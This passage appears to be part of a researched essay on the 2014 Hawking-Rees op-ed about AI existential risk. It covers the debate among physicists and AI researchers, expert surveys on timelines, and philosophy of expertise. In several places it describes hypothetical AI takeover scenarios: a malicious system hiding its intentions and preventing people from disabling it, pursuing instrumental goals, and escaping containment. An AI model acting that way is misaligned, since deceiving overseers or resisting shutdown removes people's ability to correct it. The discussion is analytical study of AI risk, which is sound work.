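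Tegmark emphasized limits like these in *Life 3.0*. He put the ultimate limit on computing power at 10^33 times that of the computers of his day. Reaching it would take about 110 doublings, or more than two centuries even if computing power doubled every two years. He concluded that life's distant future is in some ways easier to analyse than its near future, because the laws of physics limit what life can eventually do.

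That may be true of the limits, but they are little help in forecasting. For example, physicists have known since 1905 that nothing can travel faster than light, but this didn't help anyone predict how fast airliners would fly. The limit for real silicon chips is also far closer than Tegmark's. Their efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would take about twenty years to use up the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues foresaw.

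Fast hardware also does not settle when human-level AI will arrive. By 2023, companies could buy chips that did 10^15 operations a second, but they did not have human-level AI. Carlsmith, whose estimates covered the hardware, had already warned that the right software "may be very hard to create".

Sceptics have drawn on the same physics. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, though not impossible in principle, because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. It cites the supercomputer Frontier, which used 21 megawatts to do 1.685 × 10^18 operations a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate, Frontier was doing the work of almost 1,700 brains with the electricity of a small town. The argument works only if superintelligence needs vastly more computing than that, and the paper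 notes that comparing brains with computers this way is not straightforward.

### Goals, control and early work

Nobody can tell from a chip's speed or power consumption what the system running on it will try to do. An electricity company could run its AI system on the same computers whether its engineers told the system to minimize blackouts or to keep customers supplied. A grid with no customers would meet the first goal but not the second.

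Tegmark tried to begin his account of goals with physics. He pointed out that one can write each physical law in two equivalent ways, as the past causing the future or as nature optimising something. Light passing from air into water, for example, takes the quickest route, much as a lifeguard runs further along the beach before swimming out to someone in trouble. He then discussed groups of particles that become better at absorbing energy from their surroundings, and living things, whose feelings evolved as rules of thumb that helped them reproduce.

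This elegant account fits a ray of light, a bacterium and a saint equally well, so it doesn't help anyone work out what a superintelligence would want.

Physics is a little more relevant to whether people could stop a dangerous AI. A powerful computer needs a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, which makes a machine like Frontier hard to hide. But Russell's concern, as Slate Star Codex summarises it, is that a truly malicious system would hide its malice and keep people from disabling it. The reviewer adds that Russell imagines thousands of AI systems doing everything from driving cars to choosing what people read, and that keeping them all in boxes is no more plausible than keeping electricity in a box. Cosmologists are no better placed than anyone else to judge these arguments, which are about deception and dependence.

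Russell used an example from astronomy to argue that early work would help. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he asked, would people wait until 2068 to start on a solution? The example is a good reply to those who say a distant danger can wait, because when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. But astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and would know its mass and the force needed to deflect it, while AI researchers have no comparable way to predict the danger and don't know what they will have to change to prevent it.

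### How physicists think about catastrophe

Physicists and astronomers may also have taken AI risk seriously partly because their work accustomed them to thinking about very long periods. A review of *Life 3.0* quotes Tegmark's hope that life will flourish "for billions or trillions of years", perhaps because of decisions people make in our lifetime. For someone who thinks this way, even a small chance of extinction is very bad, since so much future life would be lost. This is a reason to care more about a given risk, but it doesn't make the risk more likely, and it applies to asteroids and engineered viruses as much as to AI.

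Another influence is the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same month, and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Physicists have good reason to be wary when a leading expert says a technology will never work.

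Physics also offers an example of a technology that is possible but slow to arrive. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, and physicists have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s, but none existed when the op-ed appeared in 2014. Known physics permitted both the bomb and the fusion power station, but it did not indicate that the bomb would take twelve years and the power station more than sixty.

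Physicists also calculate the chance of disaster, as Hut and Rees did for particle accelerators in 1983. Cegłowski opened his talk with the most famous case. In 1945, some of the physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb asked whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and helium, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. The fireball would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. If the fusing nitrogen heated the air around it faster than the heat escaped, the reaction would spread.

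The physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Idle Words attributes their confidence to the laws of nuclear reactions, which were "straightforward and fairly well understood." Cegłowski then turned to the fear of a "runaway reaction" in machine intelligence, which has no such laws, though he left his audience to notice the difference.

In a chain reaction, each event sets off an average of r further events. If r is less than 1, the reaction dies out, and if r is more than 1, it grows until something stops it. One can describe Good's intelligence explosion in the same way if each improvement an AI system makes to itself leads to an average of r more improvements of the same size. With r = 0.5, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 improvements, counting the first, before the process dies out. With r = 0.9, the total is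 10. With r = 1.1, the total keeps growing until the system runs into some other obstacle.

Physicists can work out r for a lump of uranium because they have measured how neutrons behave in it, but no one has a theory that gives r for AI research. That r might start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out, or it might rise as AI systems become better researchers.

Hut and Rees's method doesn't help either. They didn't need to understand everything that happens in a collision, because cosmic rays had already produced vast numbers of similar ones without destroying anything. There is no comparable record for superintelligent machines. This may be why Wilczek and his fellow reviewers could firmly rule out a disaster at the Brookhaven collider, while he gave no probability of a catastrophe in his essay on AI.

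Cegłowski's comparison is a fair objection to anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion as if it were a matter of physics, but it is a poor reason to relax. The Los Alamos physicists went ahead with their test after calculating that it was safe, and AI developers have no such calculation.

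## Why did AI researchers object, and were they really unworried?

In the years after the op-ed, many AI researchers thought Hawking and Rees should not be raising the alarm. Press reports often lumped their objections together: Hawking doesn't work in AI, the people who do know how hard it is, the danger is centuries away, and talking about it does harm. These objections need separate answers. Journalists also often said that real AI researchers weren't worried, a claim we can check against several surveys.

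### "They don't work in AI themselves"

In July 2017 the technology website TechCrunch asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, whether he agreed with Musk that AI was an existential threat. According to an extract in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, Brooks named Hawking and Rees among those who thought so and said that they "share a common thread, in that: they don't work in AI themselves."

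Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, cited this interview in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). He wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who lack work experience in the field." The Irish Times, in *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017), quoted a version in which they had "no formal training in the field", so Calo seems to have softened the charge before publication.

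The writer Ramez Naam had made the same point in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a 2015 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He observed that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted four people who were. One of them, Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, said that most people who worried about a machine removing its own safeguards weren't even computer scientists.

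The objection is accurate about Hawking and Rees, and it is a reason to give their opinions less weight if there is nothing else to go on. But it doesn't show that anything they said was wrong. Hawking's argument about instrumental goals came from Omohundro, a former computer science professor, and Russell had signed the op-ed. Calo mentioned Russell in a footnote as one of a "handful of AI experts" who shared Musk's worry.

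The rule would also exclude some of the people who invoked it. Calo is a lawyer, and Naam wrote that he was not an AI researcher, although he had managed some. Like Hawking, both were passing on what they had learned from specialists, which is sensible for an outsider.

### "We know how hard it is"

Brooks's better reason for mentioning his trade was that people who work in AI, he told TechCrunch, know "how hard it is to get anything to actually work" as a product. He thought outsiders misjudge machines because they judge them as they would judge people. A person who plays the board game Go at championship level can almost certainly also explain the rules, and would notice if the building were on fire. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion, people assumed it could also do "just about anything", but it could only play Go.

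This is a fair criticism of the op-ed, which moved quickly from Siri and a quiz-show computer to machines that outwit political leaders. Other researchers agreed that such systems were a long way from general intelligence. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) drew on interviews with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of the AI company Vicarious. One quotation in it says that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, although Musk had invested in it to keep an eye on the field.

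In an essay on his website, Brooks (2017) agreed with the op-ed that human-level AI is possible in principle, and said he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he thought it was much further off than most commentators supposed. He said no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He added that although biologists had known the full wiring of a tiny worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, a project to simulate the worm was not yet halfway done.

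The first of these measures has not held up well. Less than ten years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The worm turned out not to matter much, because engineers made progress without copying a nervous system.

Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google and was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu when Splinter interviewed him in 2015 for *The case against killer robots*. He pointed out that translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Two years later Google researchers published a new design for neural networks, the transformer, and programs based on it now translate fluently. Ng was right that something was missing, but even the people who build AI systems, and know their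 limits best, can't reliably tell from those limits how soon someone will overcome them.

Brooks also complained that the people he argued with treated future AI as magic. He compared people who fear superintelligence to Isaac Newton being handed an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play music and show him his own *Principia*, but he wouldn't know how it worked, so he couldn't guess its limits. He might think it could run forever, since he knew nothing of batteries, or that it could turn lead into gold. Whenever Brooks doubted that superintelligence could do something, his opponents told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, which he rightly said is not an argument.

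It is a good warning against stories in which a machine can do whatever the plot needs. But Newton would have been just as wrong to assume that the phone could do no more than he had already seen. If nobody knows a technology's limits, we can't be sure they are low enough to make it safe.

### What would a machine want?

Several researchers also made arguments about AI's goals. Physics helps least with this part of the case, and the researchers' own experience might have counted most. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought it assumes that a clever computer will have a will of its own and create its own goals. Calo reports that LeCun made a similar point by saying that computers don't have testosterone.

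In a 2016 Q&A on the website Quora, LeCun argued that evolution gave people the drives that make them violent or jealous, and that intelligent machines won't have such drives unless engineers build them in. If someone did build a dangerous system, he said, others could build a more specialised one solely to destroy it. He argued that the specialised system would win if both had equal computing power, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.

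The biologist on Reddit had put the same argument about evolution to Hawking, and Hawking's answer about instrumental goals still applies. LeCun's specialised defender is a more original idea, but it would work only if people noticed the danger in time and the dangerous system had not already acquired more computers than they had.

Brooks and Calo tried to answer the argument about badly chosen goals using its standard example, a machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to get the metal. Calo thought it unlikely that a system advanced enough to outwit all of humanity would be primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal. Brooks said no such program could ever exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing.

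These researchers were probably right that an AI system would understand human goals, but, as Tegmark pointed out, understanding a goal is not the same as sharing it. Brooks didn't give the reason his argument needed for expecting that a system which understands human goals will also adopt them.

Brooks also thought it hopeless to look for a mathematical proof that an AI system's goals match ours, as some researchers were urging at the time. He said that large teams working for years couldn't even prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He found comfort in horses, which have their own desires and are far stronger than we are. People have lived and worked with them for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". But horses are a comforting example mostly because people are smarter than they are.

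In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski attacked the link between intelligence and power, with Hawking as his example. If Hawking wanted to put his cat in a carrier and the cat didn't want to go, he said, Hawking's intelligence would be no use. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI system on a server would have no body and, like Hawking, would have to get its way by talking to people.

The cat example shows that Tegmark skipped a step when he wrote that a superintelligence "will therefore prevail". But Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. Although he could barely move for decades, he got many people to do things for him, including an editor who put the op-ed at the top of a front page.

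### "Like worrying about overpopulation on Mars"

Ng's interview also contains the best-known remark by an AI researcher in this debate. He said he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding and pollution might then kill some of them, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

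He kept using the comparison. At a machine-learning conference that December, he spoke of overpopulation on the star Alpha Centauri instead of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). In March 2016, Fortune reported that he didn't object to people setting up committees to study the question, but he said of joining one, "I don't want to be on it."

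Ng's Mars line combines two claims, that the danger is far away and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Russell answered the first claim with his asteroid comparison. People in AI safety had given the same answer before Ng's interview. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) says its writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start because they thought the research would take several decades.

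The claim that nobody can usefully work on the problem yet is harder to answer. Researchers in 1900 would have wasted their time trying to make the internet safe. Brooks made a similar argument against Musk, who wanted governments to regulate AI before it was too late. Brooks said that a new rule either changes what somebody does now or applies to nothing and is pointless. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks suggested starting with the self-driving system in Musk's own cars.

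Brooks was right to ask, and the op-ed contained no answer, since it proposed no specific measure. But his point is a stronger objection to premature laws than to research. A mathematician can study why a system might resist being switched off without knowing who will build it or when.

The Mars comparison also assumes that the problem will grow slowly. A colony would fill up over generations, so people could see it happening and respond. If machines improved themselves as fast as Good imagined, people might not have time to do so. The blogger Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought in 2015 that the two sides mostly disagreed about whether people could deal with the problem when it arose or would have to prepare beforehand.

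### "Talking about it does harm"

Some researchers feared for their own field. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". When AI falls short of expectations, funders lose patience, and warnings that it might end the world raise expectations just as advertising does. Four years later, Google's head of AI, John Giannandrea, called the leap to talk of superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" (quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*). The funding collapse that LeCun feared didn't come, and investment in AI has since risen far above its 2013 level.

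The more lasting complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the loss of jobs, which he considered much more serious. Calo thought this distraction was the strongest argument against dwelling on the apocalypse. He quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world. Cegłowski similarly argued in his talk that the pressing ethical questions were about how people use machine learning to exploit other people.

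Calo worried that policymakers would give the danger disproportionate attention, but he didn't want them to ignore it. If there was any risk to humanity, he wrote, "some thought and debate is worthwhile".

In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. They showed people news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then asked how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, immediate harms worried people more than catastrophe did.

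This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It's weaker evidence against Calo, who was thinking of policymakers and research money. A person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a committee with one afternoon for AI has to divide that time between them.

### Alexander's list

Popular Science said that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them, now or in the future". Alexander replied in May 2015 with a list of AI researchers who took the matter seriously. He had noticed that people at first asked for anyone respectable who believed in AI risk, and that once Hawking, Gates and Musk said they did, the same kind of people asked for real experts in the field.

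His list has ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. To qualify, a researcher had to be either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry. Besides Russell and Omohundro, the list includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, said that future AI systems "will not be under our control".

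Alexander's list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was concerned. But he also counted people who merely expected a "singularity" soon, and some of them looked forward to it. Moravec, for example, welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. And because Alexander went looking for names, the list can't show how common the concern was. He accused the press of picking the same few sceptics over and over, but he openly acknowledged that his own list was selective too.

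Alexander's post is most useful on the sceptics. LeCun, when asked to clarify, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and establish guidelines. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft compared the fear of today's software taking over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but thought the stakes justified some investment even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem and nobody to panic. That was roughly true in 2015, when even Tegmark didn't want to slow AI down.

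### What the surveys found

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* puts the median date for a 50% chance at 2040 and the overall response rate at 31%. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, and presumably took the idea of such machines more seriously than most people.

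The hundred most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied, best represent the mainstream. AI Impacts gives 2040 for them too, but its figures for this group are identical to those for everyone combined, which looks like a copying error. A later Slate Star Codex post gives 2050. On average, these researchers estimated an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome amounting to existential catastrophe, compared with 18% for the whole sample.

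Etzioni distrusted these figures and ran his own one-question poll in March 2016. The American association for AI sent it to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long records of achievement, and asked them when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five, and 25% chose never.

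Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, claiming that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked respondents about any threat. Etzioni had treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so took anyone who gave that answer to be unworried. Russell himself had given it. Russell and Dafoe wrote that by the same reasoning we should ignore climate change, and that one could just as well report that 75% of the experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

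They were right about the reasoning, but their own evidence was thin. They cited Bostrom's finding that more than half of the most-cited researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but there were only 29 replies, so "more than half" could mean fifteen people. The outcomes they counted also included "on balance bad", which can fall far short of extinction. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said that they still differed on many details.

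Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has since done much larger surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. The survey included a question about Russell's argument that a highly capable system with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, reported on Slate Star Codex that 70% said the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Only 5% called it one of the most important problems in the field, and 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems.

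So most researchers in 2016 accepted the argument and didn't feel much urgency about it. This is close to Ng's position, without the ridicule.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, she and her colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had published in six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

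| Who was asked | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| The 100 most cited among them | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| Fellows of the AI association, 2016 | 80 (41%) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Authors at major conferences, 2016 | 352 (22%) | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| Authors at two conferences, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | At least 5% (median) |
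| Authors in six venues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5%, or 10% on one question (median) |

The dates are not strictly comparable, because Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person, while Grace asked when they could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These should be nearly the same thing, but the forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. The answer format mattered too: people who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Such large differences suggest that the researchers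 had no settled view.

Their record on particular tasks is also mixed. The 2016 respondents thought machines would need nearly fifty years to do original, high-level mathematical research, but it took about ten. Knowing how AI works evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting it, as Grace and her colleagues acknowledge.

A common criticism of the 2023 survey is that only 15% of the people contacted responded, and that worried people may have been more likely to respond. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similarly bad, the same as respondents overall.

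That comparison is good evidence that activists didn't produce the figure. It also means that people who say they have hardly considered the question give the same number. For some of them, 5% may just be a polite way of saying "unlikely". The surveys show that most AI researchers won't rule out the risk, but they can't show that those researchers have worked out how large it is.

Even if everyone who ignored the 2023 survey invitation thought the danger was zero, about a thousand published AI researchers would still have put it at 10% or more if 38% of respondents did. That is enough to counter the claim that real researchers weren't worried.

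The researchers were also divided about the intelligence explosion. The median respondent in 2023 gave roughly even odds that the argument for it was broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Grace and her colleagues conclude that the typical respondent didn't expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

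In the surveys, the typical AI researcher expected human-level AI around the middle of this century. Hawking had allowed up to 100 years and Rees a few centuries, so their worry does not seem to have come from expecting AI sooner than the experts did. Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years was further from his colleagues' median than Hawking's was.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon".

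### After Hinton and Bengio

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for the work on neural networks that underlies almost all modern AI. Bengio had already signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the end of May, Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

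Nobody could now say that the people who warned of extinction all worked outside AI. Bengio's change of mind was especially awkward for that argument, because Popular Science had presented him in 2015 as one of the genuine researchers who knew better than Gates. Even then, Bengio hadn't ruled out the danger. LeCun cited him that year for the view that "we have quite a bit of time". Bengio and Hinton came to doubt this because AI systems had improved much faster than they expected.

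Their change of mind doesn't strengthen Hawking's original reasons, which could have been weak even if he was right in 2014. Ng could likewise have had good reasons and still been wrong. The rest of the field only partly followed them. In Grace's survey in autumn 2023, after both public statements, the forecast date for human-level AI was thirteen years earlier than it had been in 2022, but the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still about 5%.

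Once it became hard to argue that the people worried about AI lacked credentials in the field, critics relied more on the argument that the worry was a distraction. Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?* quotes a Washington Post article from that May, which reported that some of the field's most respected scientists were bringing their forecasts forward, while many researchers and engineers said the fear wasn't "rooted in good science" and distracted from problems such as copyright and privacy.

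In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. He told the Nobel organisation by phone that he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he said that these systems really do understand what they are saying. It was odd for an AI researcher to hope for credibility from a physics prize, since critics had told physicists that they weren't AI researchers. However, the Nobel committee had judged his work on neural networks, not his opinion about what they understand or might do.

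LeCun has not joined his fellow prizewinners in their warnings. He thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and have no adequate model of the physical world, and he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of system. If he is right about language models, there is more time to prepare. He also expects engineers to keep future machines under control by giving them goals and limits, but whether they can is in dispute, since nobody has yet shown how to do it reliably.

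Brooks is also still a sceptic, but in 2026 he mainly criticised salesmanship. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reported in February that Brooks called Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking". One can believe this and still worry about software, which can break into a computer without a physical body.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised a newer objection, that even very capable AI will change the world slowly because businesses and governments take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They think this leaves time to keep people in charge with ordinary methods such as audits, access limits and monitoring. Their argument depends on how firms and governments will behave under competition, and AI researchers have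 no more training in that subject than Hawking had.

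## How much should a warning from outside the field count?

Most people who read a warning about AI cannot check it for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. The economist Scott Sumner described this position on Econlib in March 2017, after Vox had asked 17 people about the dangers of AI. Sumner saw "really smart people" on both sides. He knew from economists' similar split over the minimum wage that such disagreement means nobody knows enough to say who is right. He wrote that he would not relax until "Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Nick Bostrom and all the other experts" did.

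A reader replied that these experts were a physicist, a philosopher and two technologists who had not worked extensively on AI, and asked to hear from people who had.

Philosophers and sociologists who study expertise would mostly agree with readers who doubt that Hawking was an authority on AI risk. But under their theories, AI researchers aren't full authorities on it either, because building AI systems teaches people only part of what they would need to know to judge it.

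### Five tests for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), a philosopher, asked in *Experts* how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and can use them to answer new questions. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it but may be wrong about the main question. Nobody can yet show that their beliefs about AI existential risk are true, so people can only claim to be experts in the weaker sense.

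Goldman listed five things a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them (as reflected in their degrees and jobs, for example), their interests and biases, and their past record. The "not an AI expert" objection uses only the third.

Past record may be the best of the five tests. In 2000 only an astronomer could predict whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if a novice can't tell what. The test fails for human extinction, which can happen only once, so nobody can build a record of predicting it. The nearest substitute is a record of forecasting AI progress, and AI researchers' record on that is mixed.

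Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Both sides of the AI debate also had something to gain. Researchers at technology companies would not want the public to fear their work, while Tegmark's institute needed people to think the danger worth studying. Sumner wrote that the calm of people working in AI did not reassure him, because he would expect them to be calm "even if there were hidden dangers." If he was right, their calm was no evidence that AI was safe, and the same reasoning applies to a warning that someone would have given whether or not the danger was real.

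Experts' arguments are usually the hardest thing for a novice to judge, because they rest on facts that only specialists can check. The case for AI risk is unusual because anyone can follow the reasoning about instrumental goals, though it takes technical knowledge to judge whether engineers will build systems that would pursue them. A reader could therefore check part of the case Hawking made on Reddit without trusting him. The op-ed left that reasoning out, so its readers had to take more on trust than necessary.

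Goldman also thought a novice could learn something by watching experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. But he warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

### Trespassing, and how to do it properly

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, and Pauling accused them of fraud. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses him as the standard example of an expert who passes judgement outside his expertise. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires both evidence and the skill to interpret it. Trespassers lack one or both in the new field, and if they reach the truth, they do so by luck.

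Many important questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions, and gives the example of what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists, oceanographers and fossil experts all study. Ballantyne concluded that anyone who answers such a question confidently from inside a single field is trespassing, even though no field owns the question. This makes trespassing much more common than cases like Pauling's suggest.

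A trespasser might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that evidence from their own field settles the matter. Neither reply would have helped Hawking, because machine learning is plainly relevant to AI risk, and physics settles only whether superintelligence is possible and how fast its hardware could run.

The remaining defence is that a good scientist's skills carry over to other fields. Ballantyne thought this would be the most common excuse and reviewed the psychological research on it. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it again. Their knowledge carried over, but only to a very similar task. Skills carry over much less well to a different setting. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while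 selling food in the street failed at similar ones on paper in school.

People can also apply a skill where it does harm. When researchers told pupils that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he "only had to add".

Rees's method for particle colliders doesn't carry over to AI, because superintelligence has no natural record like that of cosmic rays. Similarly, Ballantyne wrote that if the boys in his example had next had to shoot into an unfamiliar liquid, nobody could have counted on their lesson about water. Neither Rees nor Wilczek made the captain's-age mistake of producing a number for AI anyway.

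Ballantyne's standard is less strict than it sounds, because he objects to confident opinions, not to investigation. The op-ed was mostly a call for research. Its claims about the intelligence explosion were more confident, and Hawking's later 100-year forecast was more confident still.

Ballantyne also suggested that, because people must trespass to answer most important questions, they "should never trespass alone" and should try out their answers on a colleague from the other field. The op-ed's three physicists did this by writing with Russell, so they largely met Ballantyne's standard, although the headlines then left Russell out. Ballantyne admitted that trespassers can't easily tell whether their colleague's views are typical of the field. The surveys later showed that the urgency of Russell's concern was not typical.

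Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers, people who make judgments outside their field, can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they know how and to whom to defer. Deferring, for them, means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. Rees did this when he discussed *Our Final Century*, and Hawking did it in his Reddit answers about timing. The op-ed did it badly, because it didn't mention that many AI researchers thought such fears premature.

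Some critics distrust the idea of trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their lane and asks who gets to define the boundaries. That reading is unfair to Ballantyne, who wants more collaboration across fields. But Smith's question is a good one to ask about AI risk, because researchers who could declare their field's safety off limits to outsiders would be judging their own case.

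### What the speaker should tell the audience

A trespasser who has done all this preparation can still mislead the public, who may not know where the speaker's expertise ends. Gerken (2023), in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration*, calls what an expert in one field says about another "expert trespassing testimony." His rule, as given in Satta (2022), *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, is that if the audience is likely to take the speaker for an expert on the matter, the speaker should say that this isn't expert testimony.

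The op-ed didn't follow this rule. A careful reader could work out from the biographies that only Russell was a computer scientist, but the op-ed never stated that the other three were writing outside their fields, and a Nobel Prize suggests authority even outside the winner's field. One sentence stating this limit would have fixed the problem, though the news reports would probably have left it out.

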